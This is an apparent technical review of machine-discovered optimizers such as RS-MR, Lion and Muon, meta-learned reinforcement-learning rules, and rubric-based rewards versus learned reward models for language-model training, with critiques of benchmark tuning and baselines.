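The first line declares that the program is for weight matrices, and `polar` is Muon's step for evening out an update. The Lion search could not reach Muon, which takes four lines here.

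A compiler checks every program before any training and rejects those with errors, such as applying `polar` to a vector or producing an update with the wrong shape for the weights. As in the Lion search, passing these checks doesn't show that a program trains anything well.

The search divides the work among four language-model roles:

- **Theorist:** reads the record of earlier candidates and failures, and proposes a mechanism to try.
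- **Designer:** turns the proposal into several different programs.
- **Engineer:** compiles the programs, makes limited repairs, and trains models with the ones that pass. It can't change the compiler.
- **Reviewer:** scores each program for validity, novelty, performance, progress to the largest model and behaviour across sizes.

Training runs use models of four sizes, from 50 million to 514 million weights. If the same failures keep returning, the Reviewer can also trigger a small extension of the language, such as an operation that smoothly blends two versions of an update. These extensions are abbreviations, which the system expands into existing operations before compiling. They make some programs easier to reach but don't let the language express any new rules, although Li and colleagues present them as a remedy for mechanisms it can't express. The compiler's checks still apply.

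### RS-MR in seven lines

The optimizer that Li and colleagues selected is called RS-MR. With some names simplified, its rule is

```
1  m = b1 * m + (1 - b1) * g
2  s = 0.9 * s + 0.1 * sigmoid(block_cos(m, g) / tau)
3  u = polar(row_norm(m))
4  alpha = 1 + 0.3 * sigmoid(rms(m * m) / 0.1)
5  u = u / clip(alpha)
6  a = sigmoid(block_cos(u, g) / 0.15)
7  update = s * a * u
```

Lines 1 and 3 are Muon, except that they bring the rows of the momentum matrix to a common size before applying `polar`. Lines 2 and 6 compute two gates for each block of the matrix. `block_cos` is 1 when two blocks point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and `sigmoid` maps any number to between 0 and 1. The fast gate `a` is therefore about 0.999 for a block whose proposed update matches the current gradient, 0.5 for an unrelated one and 0.001 for an opposed one. The slow gate `s` averages the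 agreement between momentum and gradient over about ten steps. Line 7 uses both gates to shrink each block.

A reader can infer some properties from the code alone. Both gates are positive, so they can shrink an entry of the update but never reverse it. Line 4 can vary the size of the update by no more than 13%, because its input is never negative, which keeps the sigmoid between 0.5 and 1 and `alpha` between 1.15 and 1.3. This is surprising because Li and colleagues describe the line as damping that prevents excessive updates and count it among the three main mechanisms.

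In practice it probably does much less. If a gradient with norm 1 is spread evenly over a matrix of 1,408 by 1,408 weights, `alpha` differs from 1.15 by less than one part in a million. The line then just divides by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate slightly. As with the arcsine in Lion's ancestor, a reviewer would want to see a run without the line.

Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on NanoChat, an open-source training setup, by training a language model with 1.1 billion weights on about 3.15 billion tokens of text. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, where lower is better. RS-MR reached 0.7984 and Muon 0.8029, a 0.57% improvement, while RS-MR used 0.39% more optimizer memory. RS-MR also scored better at every check during the run.

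This is good evidence that the search found something at least competitive with Muon, and all ten discovered programs in the comparison beat it. But it is poor evidence for RS-MR in particular, because the five best programs lie within 0.00007 bits per byte of one another and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether such a gap is more than chance. They also don't describe any tuning of Muon's learning rate. RS-MR shrinks Muon's update by varying amounts, so a natural control would be Muon with smaller steps.

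It is also unclear how much the four roles contributed. The main text credits RS-MR to the whole pipeline, but an appendix labels all ten programs as discoveries of OpenEvolve, a separate tool for evolving programs.

RS-MR trains only the weight matrices inside the model's layers. AdamW trains everything else, including the embeddings and the output layer, which together make up more than half of the 1.1 billion weights, judging by the memory figures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from this one benchmark. A reader can work out what each of the rule's seven lines computes, but they leave the theoretical reason for its gain over Muon to future work.

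### A side-by-side test in reinforcement learning

These results come from different tasks, so they don't show which route works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the routes directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game. Its policy gives a probability to each action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

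The researchers started with neural components trained by evolution strategies or, in one case, by gradients. They distilled each component into two networks, one of the same size and one half as wide, and also distilled the simpler components into formulas. Separately, they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, to improve a hand-written rule, showing it the scores of its earlier attempts.

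The components were of three kinds. LPO, from *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), computes a penalty that discourages large changes to the policy. LPG, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), replaces the policy's whole update rule. The other two, No Features and OPEN, are optimizers. No Features uses the weight, its gradient and running averages. OPEN also uses signals such as the depth of the layer and how active each neuron is.

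Every component except LPG and the recurrent OPEN was trained once on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and once on MinAtar, a set of simple arcade games. Tests covered ten environments with 16 runs in each. The paper reports scores only as plots and describes the outcomes as follows.

| Component | Inputs | Formula fitted to the network | Rule written by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 2 | About as good as the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
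| No Features | 8 | Poor | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG, with memory | 19 | Not tried | Not tried |

The language model's optimizers did better on new tasks partly because of tuning. Goldie and colleagues had tuned the starting rule's learning rate in every environment, including the test environments, and the language model's optimizers used those rates. For optimizers that started from plain gradient descent, the rates ranged from 0.00025 to 1.17. The neural optimizers had no such setting. Each component came from a single outer training run, so the 16 test runs don't measure how much finding it depended on luck.

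Distilling the component into another network of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks without extra environment runs, but the new network is as opaque as the original.

### Where symbolic distillation breaks down

Distillation works with two inputs, and a person can even do it by hand. The researchers who trained the LPO network studied it and wrote a closed formula based on it. The regression did poorly with eight inputs, and one resulting optimizer produced invalid numbers in new environments. With 20 inputs, it produced formulas that were almost constant. The one fitted after training on Ant uses only two of its 20 inputs, a random number and the size of one slow average, so it ignores the current gradient.

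Goldie and colleagues did not attempt components with memory. The approach of Zheng and colleagues would have required giving the regression the last 20 values of every input, or 380 variables for LPG's 19 inputs. Goldie and colleagues conclude that symbolic distillation can't handle more than a few inputs. But the number of inputs isn't the only factor. With the default window, the best formula of Zheng and colleagues had up to 60 variables, and it fitted much better than the formulas with 20 raw gradients. A good fit seems to need inputs that already contain most of the rule's computation.

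The formulas that did come out are not always easy to read. For the No Features optimizer trained on Ant, the printed program includes `sin(cos(relu(-0.06)))`, which is just the constant 0.84. After simplification, the rule is

$$0.00036\,\tanh\!\left(\exp\!\left(\frac{1.15\,p + g + m_{0.5} + m_{0.999} + \tanh(m_{0.99}) - 0.32}{1.6}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the weight, $g$ its gradient and each $m$ a running average. An exponential is always positive, so the result is positive for every possible gradient, and on its own the formula would push all weights in the same direction. It makes sense only if other code shifts the outputs, for instance by subtracting their average.

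Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model rather than using symbolic distillation in almost every case where a starting rule exists. They also dispute Chen and colleagues' suggestion that symbolic rules generalise better. Their experiments support the recommendation but test only part of the suggestion, because they leave out direct search over programs, the method that found Lion. Scoring thousands of programs in simulated environments would have taken too much computation. Direct search is possible on simple tasks, however. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) used it to search for loss functions and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. When they started from an existing algorithm instead, they found two rules that also worked on Atari games.

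### What the language model wrote

The penalty rules are short enough to check completely. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let $A$ be the action's advantage, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. For each action, training raises $rA$ minus the penalty. A valid penalty is never negative, and both its value and its slope are zero at $r = 1$.

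Both penalties written by the language model meet all three conditions. So does the formula distilled after training on Ant, because it divides a quantity that is never positive by one that is always negative. The formula distilled after training on MinAtar fails as printed. At $r = 1.1$ and $A = -1$ it gives about −0.05, and for $A = 1$ its slope at $r = 1$ is 0.57. Code outside the formula may correct this, so a reviewer would have to read that code too.

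Meeting the conditions doesn't make a penalty effective. PPO, the hand-written method from which the language model started, removes any benefit from moving $r$ beyond 1.2 for good actions or below 0.8 for bad ones. For good actions, the language model's rule from Ant instead uses the penalty $A(\ln r - 0.2)^2$ once $\ln r$ exceeds 0.2. The benefit of raising $r$ a little further is then

$$A\left(1 - \frac{2(\ln r - 0.2)}{r}\right)$$

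The fraction peaks at about 0.60, when $r$ is 3.3, so the benefit never reaches zero. The same calculation for the other cases gives the points at which each rule stops rewarding further change:

| Penalty | Good actions | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Language model, trained on Ant | never | about 0.61 |
| Language model, trained on MinAtar | about 1.19 | never |

Goldie and colleagues call the two rules very similar, but each lacks the brake that the other has. This could be one reason both did worse than the neural version on their training tasks, though confirming it would require testing each rule with its missing brake restored.

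Reading the program also suggests why the language model failed on OPEN. Its program from Ant multiplies each update by one minus the layer's relative depth. The last layer has a relative depth of 1, so it never changes. The program then divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which multiplies the update by ten million when the neuron is silent. A reviewer could reject the program because of either line without training an agent.

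The model's own explanations are less reliable than its code. Goldie and colleagues rated its rules the most interpretable, partly because it explains them in words. In the program that started from Adam, the comments describe one running average as fast and another as slow, but under the definition in the prompt, the first is slow and the second is fast. The prompt's example program also contradicts that definition, so the people who wrote the prompt may have introduced the mistake.

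### DiscoRL and the readable alternatives

The strongest case for staying with a neural rule is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, a network that supplies the loss function for training agents. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a large number of agents with the same network, each in its own environment, and repeatedly adjusted the network in the direction that improved the agents' performance. One version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Another, Disco103, learned from those games and two other sets of environments.

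According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57, a neural rule, scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of its results, and beat earlier hand-designed rules, which are readable. Oh and colleagues describe it as better than or competitive with the state of the art on other benchmarks. They also report that it improved as they added more varied environments, which a fixed formula with a few constants might not do.

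No published work compares any of the machine-found readable rules above with DiscoRL on Atari. Goldie and colleagues tested on much smaller games, and Co-Reyes and colleagues published four years before DiscoRL. Language models have since written readable learning rules for other settings. For instance, according to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, *AlphaEvolve* produced a new algorithm for games with hidden information that outperformed the best existing ones. However, such games need a different kind of algorithm than Atari does.

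DiscoRL may also need less tuning than a hand-written rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports a search over learning rates and a second setting for both Disco103 and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. On two tasks, tuning raised MAPPO's score by 0.062 and 0.121, and Disco103's by 0.001 and 0.016. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and only MAPPO's gain on the first task is clearly above zero.

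Finding such a rule doesn't always require a large laboratory. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows DiscoRL's procedure with smaller agents and much shorter training, and its discovery run took about 616 GPU-hours on eight GPUs.

DeepMind has released the weights of Disco103, so anyone can try to distil it, but even a formula that fits closely might not be readable. DiscoRL's agents make extra predictions whose meaning nobody defined in advance, and the network uses them to compute the loss. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions anticipate large rewards or how random the agent's future choices will be. Nobody knows what the others represent, so even a short formula containing them would be hard to interpret.

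## How much performance the readable optimizer costs

The most direct way to measure how much performance Lion loses by being readable would be to train the same models with Lion and with a neural optimizer, allowing each the same number of tuning runs. No published study appears to have done this for Lion and either VeLO or any of its successors. The available evidence is indirect and comes from comparisons of each kind of optimizer with AdamW.

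### Comparing through AdamW

Suppose Lion needs 5% more training data than AdamW to reach a certain loss, and a neural optimizer needs 10% less than AdamW. The neural optimizer then needs about 14% less data than Lion. This holds only if the studies comparing each optimizer with AdamW used the same task and model size and tuned AdamW equally well.

Comparing optimizers' speedups without accounting for test conditions can give absurd results. Metz and colleagues report that VeLO was on average more than seven times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. In independent tests on language models, Lion was at best about as fast as AdamW in most settings. Dividing the first figure by the second would make VeLO at least seven times as fast as Lion. But VeLO's figure comes from tasks that take less than an hour on one chip, and it depends on how much Adam was tuned. VeLO's lead shrank when the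 hand-written optimizers got more tuning runs, and it did not on average beat the best of thousands of runs. On larger workloads, Rezk and colleagues found no general speedup from VeLO.

Newer neural optimizers allow a closer comparison because their developers tested them on language models. The version of Celo2 that Huang and colleagues trained beat AdamW and Muon on small models but fell behind Muon at 1.3 billion weights. Since Lion is usually a little behind AdamW on language models, a good neural optimizer probably beats Lion on small models, but nobody has measured the margin. Above a billion weights, the neural optimizers have no clear lead over hand-written rules.

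Like Lion, AdamW and Muon are readable, so a team that needs a readable optimizer can choose whichever one trains best. The performance lost by requiring readability is therefore the gap between the best neural optimizer and the best readable one. Lion's results bear on the narrower question of how good a rule Google's search produced.

### Google's results from 2023

Chen and colleagues compared Lion mainly with AdamW. When memory was limited, they compared it instead with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that stores less. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer on each task. The results selected here include tasks on which Lion gained little or nothing.

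| Task | Compared with | Other optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | AdamW | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| ImageNet, Mixer-B/16 | AdamW | 68.12% | 70.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AdamW | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| ImageNet without training on its labels, BASIC-L | Adafactor | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID score (lower is better) | AdamW | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language tests after fine-tuning, T5 with 11 billion weights | AdamW | 91.08 | 91.60 |
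| Text-to-image base model | AdamW | – | no clear improvement |
| Perplexity of language models with up to 7.5 billion weights | Adafactor | – | no difference |

Lion's largest gains are on vision transformers and similar models. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, it gained 0.11 points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such networks are easier to optimize. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the gain on ViT-B/16 from 1.96 points to 0.65.

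Lion's results on language depended on the dataset. On PG-19, a collection of books, a model with 731 million weights reached AdamW's result in half the training. On Google's internal dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion weights had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor throughout training. The 7.5-billion-weight model trained with Lion scored slightly higher on language tests, by 0.6 points on tasks that require writing an answer and 0.4 on the others, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They add that the tasks without a clear gain have very large, high-quality datasets, on which the choice of optimizer makes less difference.

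Part of Lion's lead over AdamW in the table's image results may come from the batch size. Chen and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with 4,096 images per batch, which is the best size for Lion but far above the best size for AdamW. A fairer test would have let each optimizer use its own best size. With batches of about 32,000, the lead was larger, with Lion at 77.9% and AdamW at 75.4%. Chen and colleagues expect Lion to have no advantage with batches under 64.

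Lion also saves memory. According to Ranganath, typical training with AdamW needs up to 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate values that the model computes for each batch. Four of those bytes hold the running average of the squared gradient. Lion doesn't keep this average, so it saves up to a quarter of the memory, or 4 GB per billion weights.

Chen and colleagues report that training ViT-B/16 took at least 16 chips with AdamW but only eight with Lion. The extra array that AdamW stores takes only about 0.35 GB for a model of this size, so AdamW probably exceeded the memory of eight chips by a small amount, and the next size up was 16. This result is not a reason to expect Lion to halve the number of chips in other runs.

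### How unequal tuning creates apparent gains

Developers often claim that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these claims to a poorly tuned AdamW. Several of the studies took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, with a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate.

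Suppose AdamW needs 4 billion tokens to reach a target loss with the copied learning rate and 2 billion with a tuned one. A new optimizer that its developers tuned carefully needs 2.1 billion.

| AdamW's learning rate | Tokens for AdamW | Tokens for the new optimizer | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an old recipe | 4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.90 |
| Tuned for this model | 2 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.95 |

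The new optimizer is 5% slower than AdamW, but its developers would report that it is almost twice as fast. This can happen without bad faith, because developers naturally spend more time tuning their own optimizer than a standard one.

Smaller oversights matter as well, because the real differences between good optimizers are only a few per cent. In one tuning sequence that Wen and colleagues print for a small model, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.282 with a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. A smaller batch then brought it down to 3.263. To convert such differences into speedups, they fit a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. Suppose that the curve for $D$ billion tokens is

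$$L(D) = 2 + 1.7\,D^{-0.3}$$

At 2.6 billion tokens, lowering the loss by 0.035 would then take about 10% more data. A researcher who skipped those two adjustments could credit a competing optimizer with a 10% speedup it doesn't have.

Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair. Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using 0.1 for both would favour AdamW. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an online report on the same experiments, gives 0.5 to 0.7 as a good range for Lion.

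These values also suggest that Lion and Adafactor may both have had too little weight decay to perform at their best on Google's largest language models. Chen and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 for Lion and 0.001 for Adafactor with the 7.5-billion-weight model. With a decay of 0.01, the limit on Lion's weights is 60 times looser than with 0.6, although the best value may be different for a model of that size.

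The ranking of optimizers also depends on when they are compared. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as this happens. An optimizer that leads halfway through may finish behind, so they recommend comparing only the final models.

Chen and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems by tuning the learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers. But their search may have been coarse. In all three of their published pairs of settings, the learning rates differ by exactly a factor of ten, which would be a coincidence if they had tried many values in between. In one of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, doubling the best learning rate removed most of an optimizer's advantage.

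### Independent tests of Lion

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Lion, on language models of 130, 300 and 520 million weights. They varied the training data from 20 to 160 tokens per weight because roughly 20 makes the best use of a fixed compute budget, but developers often train on many more.

For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those in its original paper and varied one setting at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. This took too much compute to repeat in full for every model size, so for some of the larger runs they retuned only the settings whose best value had shifted with scale. For Lion, these were the learning rate and one momentum factor, and for AdamW, they were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size.

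Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, and in some settings it was faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size, and Wen and colleagues left it out of their final tests at 1.2 billion weights. The speedups of 1.5 to 2 times that Google reported on smaller datasets did not reappear.

The 5% figure refers to the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss and doesn't account for how long each step takes. Chen and colleagues found that Lion usually completed 2% to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor. Measured in hours of training, Lion could therefore be as fast as AdamW, and it would still use less memory. *OmniOpt* (2026), a newer benchmark of optimizers for language models, measures time per step, memory use, stability and sensitivity to the learning rate as well as final quality.

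A second large comparison is less favourable to Lion. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models, which took about 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer on runs of moderate length and mostly kept those settings for the longer ones. Lion's position relative to AdamW changed with the batch size, the length of the run and the size of the model:

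| Model | Sequences per batch | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 32 | behind |
| 124 million weights | 256 | ahead in short runs, behind in long ones |
| 124 million weights | 512 | at least level |
| 720 million weights | 1,984 | behind |
| 520 million weights, mixture of experts | 256 | far behind in a long run |

A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

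The first three rows are consistent with Google's advice on batch size. With only 32 sequences per batch, the gradient is noisy, and Lion's sign operation turns even a tiny, unreliable value into a full step. Larger batches reduce the noise, but Semenov and colleagues still found that Lion scaled poorly at 720 million weights, where they used the largest batches in the table.

This contradicts Google's result on PG-19, where Lion was twice as fast as AdamW with a model of almost the same size. Dataset size may explain the difference. The Google team left its largest model out of the results on Wiki-40B, the other small dataset, because it overfit severely. An optimizer that reduces overfitting has an advantage on small datasets. Semenov and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of web text, more than any of their runs needed, so their models had little chance to memorise it.

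Some of their other experiments suggest that Lion can do better than it does with standard settings. With a warm-up of 8,000 or 32,000 steps instead of 2,000, Lion beat the AdamW baseline on the small model. Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 in all but the longest runs. The poor result on the mixture of experts also comes from settings that Semenov and colleagues copied from an ordinary model without retuning.

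Google found Lion less sensitive than AdamW to the learning rate and weight decay on ViT-B/16. On language models, Semenov and colleagues found Lion more sensitive than AdamW to the learning rate. Lion diverged at 0.002, a rate at which several other optimizers did best, and they had to halve its learning rate when they moved from 124 to 210 million weights. A team that switches to Lion should plan to retune the learning rate whenever the model grows.

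Semenov and colleagues also report that Lion consistently did best with what they call $\beta_1$ set to 0.99. In Google's paper, 0.99 is the value of $\beta_2$, the factor that sets how long past gradients influence Lion's updates, so the two names seem to be swapped. Semenov and colleagues suspect that a higher value could work better if it changed during training. A higher value would be closer to the 0.997 or so implied by the constants in Program 4, which the Google team rounded to 0.99 for Lion.

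In both comparisons, Lion loses ground to AdamW as language models grow. Li and colleagues also found Lion behind AdamW at 1.1 billion weights, with 0.920 bits per byte against AdamW's 0.898, though they don't describe tuning the two optimizers separately. None of these teams tested image models, so Google's gains on vision transformers still stand but lack an independent check of this kind.

### Muon and the other leading optimizers

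The optimizers that did better than Lion in these tests are readable too. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimizers treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply the gradient by other matrices. Muon was the fastest when models were trained on up to 80 tokens per weight. With more data, Soap and Kron, two other hand-written optimizers of this type, overtook it. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights. The rules that handle each weight separately, including Lion, all averaged speedups of less than 1.2.

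Muon's lead also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. NAdamW, which changes AdamW only by giving the latest gradient more influence on each step, was about as fast as Muon at that size. The speedup made no clear difference to what the models could do. On ten standard language tests, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, compared with 66.98% for Muon and 66.70% for NAdamW.

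Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight. The predicted difference is small, and a model of that size would be almost six times as large as their largest, so the prediction is more a reason to test Muon at that scale than a finding about how it performs there.

Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently. Their best optimizers for models with 720 million weights were AdEMAMix and MARS, both relatives of AdamW. The original Muon did worse than AdamW in several settings because it applied no weight decay to the matrices, but D-Muon, which corrects this, did well throughout.

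Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about Muon to batch size. The other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and MARS average out noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. The 720-million-weight test used large batches, however, so Wen and colleagues point to differences in tuning there. They used higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rate separately for the word embeddings. Since two careful teams can still disagree about which optimizer is best, a reviewer should be wary of a ranking based on one setup.

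The limits of the search language partly explain Lion's position. The search could not have found Muon or AdEMAMix. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of the gradient to AdamW's two averages, so it needs one more stored array than the search allowed. A person can still write either optimizer in a few lines.

Lion's weakness on language models is therefore poor evidence that readable rules train worse models, because the leading optimizers in these tests are also short, readable formulas. Neither comparison included a neural optimizer, though, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that one may do better on small models. A neural optimizer might also do better at sizes that nobody has tested.

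A team choosing an optimizer for a large language model today has little reason to accept an opaque one for its performance. The more practical choice is among readable rules. AdamW is the safest because so many people have used it, Muon may train somewhat faster, and Lion uses less memory than AdamW but with a small and growing loss in quality.

### Use in practice

Chen and colleagues state that Google deployed Lion in the model that predicts how likely people are to click on search adverts. Their abstract gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't say whether readability influenced the decision. The deployment is evidence that Lion is dependable enough for a system with money at stake, but it is weak evidence of how well Lion trains language models, because predicting clicks is a very different task.

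Language-model developers have been slower to give up AdamW. In 2025, Wen and colleagues wrote that the newer optimizers were not yet widely used in real training runs, citing models from DeepSeek and Meta, among others. Ranganath's May 2026 survey still describes AdamW as dominant in large-scale training. Developers do not always disclose which optimizer they use, so practice at the largest companies may differ from the public record.

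The main exception that Wen and colleagues name is Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon called MuonClip. K2 is far larger than any model in the two comparisons, so it is good evidence that a readable matrix rule can work at that scale. But we can't tell how much Muon saved without a second model of the same size, trained on the same data with a well-tuned AdamW.

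## Written rubrics in place of learned reward models

Developers who train a language model on human preferences normally use a reward model, and the rubric is the newer, readable alternative. With optimizers, by contrast, the readable component is the standard and the neural one must be shown to be worth using. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list interpretability first among the reasons for switching to rubrics, because developers can't tell from a reward model's single number why an answer scored high or low.

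### How a reward model learns its score

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a last layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred answer, $y_-$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns the difference into a probability. If the two answers score 1.3 and 0.5, the model gives a 69% probability to the choice the person made, and training pushes the scores further apart.

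The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself and a reviewer can't compare it with a standard. The data also record what people chose but not why. If people wanted accurate answers and the accurate ones were mostly longer, a network that rewards length fits the data almost as well as one that rewards accuracy. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases.

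*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion weights, scored two correct sentences about forests at 33.1 and 8.0. The first sentence may be better, but the network's output doesn't show whether that is why it scored higher.

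### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric replaces the single judgement with several smaller ones:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt, each of which is either true or false of an answer.
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight.
3. A judge model, which is a language model with instructions to grade, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. A formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
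5. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ for the verdict, which is 1 or 0, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In this example, a user writes that their father suddenly has a weak arm and slurred speech, and asks what to do. The criteria are invented, but the categories and weights come from Gunjal and colleagues.

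| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance at once | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Names stroke as a likely cause | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains in plain words what a stroke is | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids suggesting aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** |

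Answer A never tells the user to call an ambulance, but it scores the same as answer B. Most of the studies below train with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO would therefore treat A and B alike.

A reviewer can find this fault before training starts. Missing an essential criterion lowers the score more than missing all the non-essential ones only if its weight exceeds the sum of theirs, here 1.9. If both essential criteria had a weight of 2, answer A would score 0.66 and answer B 0.83. The required weight grows with the number of non-essential criteria, so a long rubric may need a different rule. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a rubric system for AI agents that use software tools, marks some criteria as non-negotiable. Violating one of these gives a penalty score to the whole group of criteria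 it belongs to.

### What training on rubrics achieves

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on roughly 20,000 medical prompts and separately on as many science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, was the judge. The team compared three kinds of rubric reward:

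- **Predefined:** every prompt gets the same short list of general criteria, such as being concise, all with equal weight.
- **Explicit:** each prompt has its own criteria, and the formula above combines the verdicts.
- **Implicit:** the judge sees the prompt's criteria and their categories, and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10.

Two baselines used the same judge without a rubric. In one, the judge rated the answer directly from 1 to 10, and in the other it saw the reference answer first. The implicit rubric did best overall. It beat direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its lead over rating with a reference answer was small.

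Of the three rubric rewards, those that were easier to review performed worse. One person could read the predefined list in full, but it did worse because it missed what individual prompts require. The explicit version lets anyone recompute the score from the verdicts, but it did worse than the implicit version, in which a neural network does the combining. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights give more control but can be brittle.

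A further experiment varied who wrote the rubrics. All the rubric rows below use the implicit method.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric version "significantly" beat rating with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Most of the benefit of a rubric over direct rating could therefore come from the reference answer. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would look better than it was. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem. None of the baselines was a trained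 reward model.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a smaller experiment in *Autorubric*, their paper on an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 320 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and judging cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

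That gain is probably too high. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they measured ten stages of the run on the validation prompts and reported the best one. When they generated new answers and had a different model grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could be due to chance.

### Checklists against trained reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues directly compared checklists with trained reward models, which the other two studies did not do. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests. To find criteria that matter, they had models of several sizes answer each request, then asked a larger model to list ways the answers could fail. A judge model with 72 billion weights scored pairs of answers on each item. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better answer in each pair, and repeated the procedure with two trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choosing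 the better answer instead.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring of whole prompts | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
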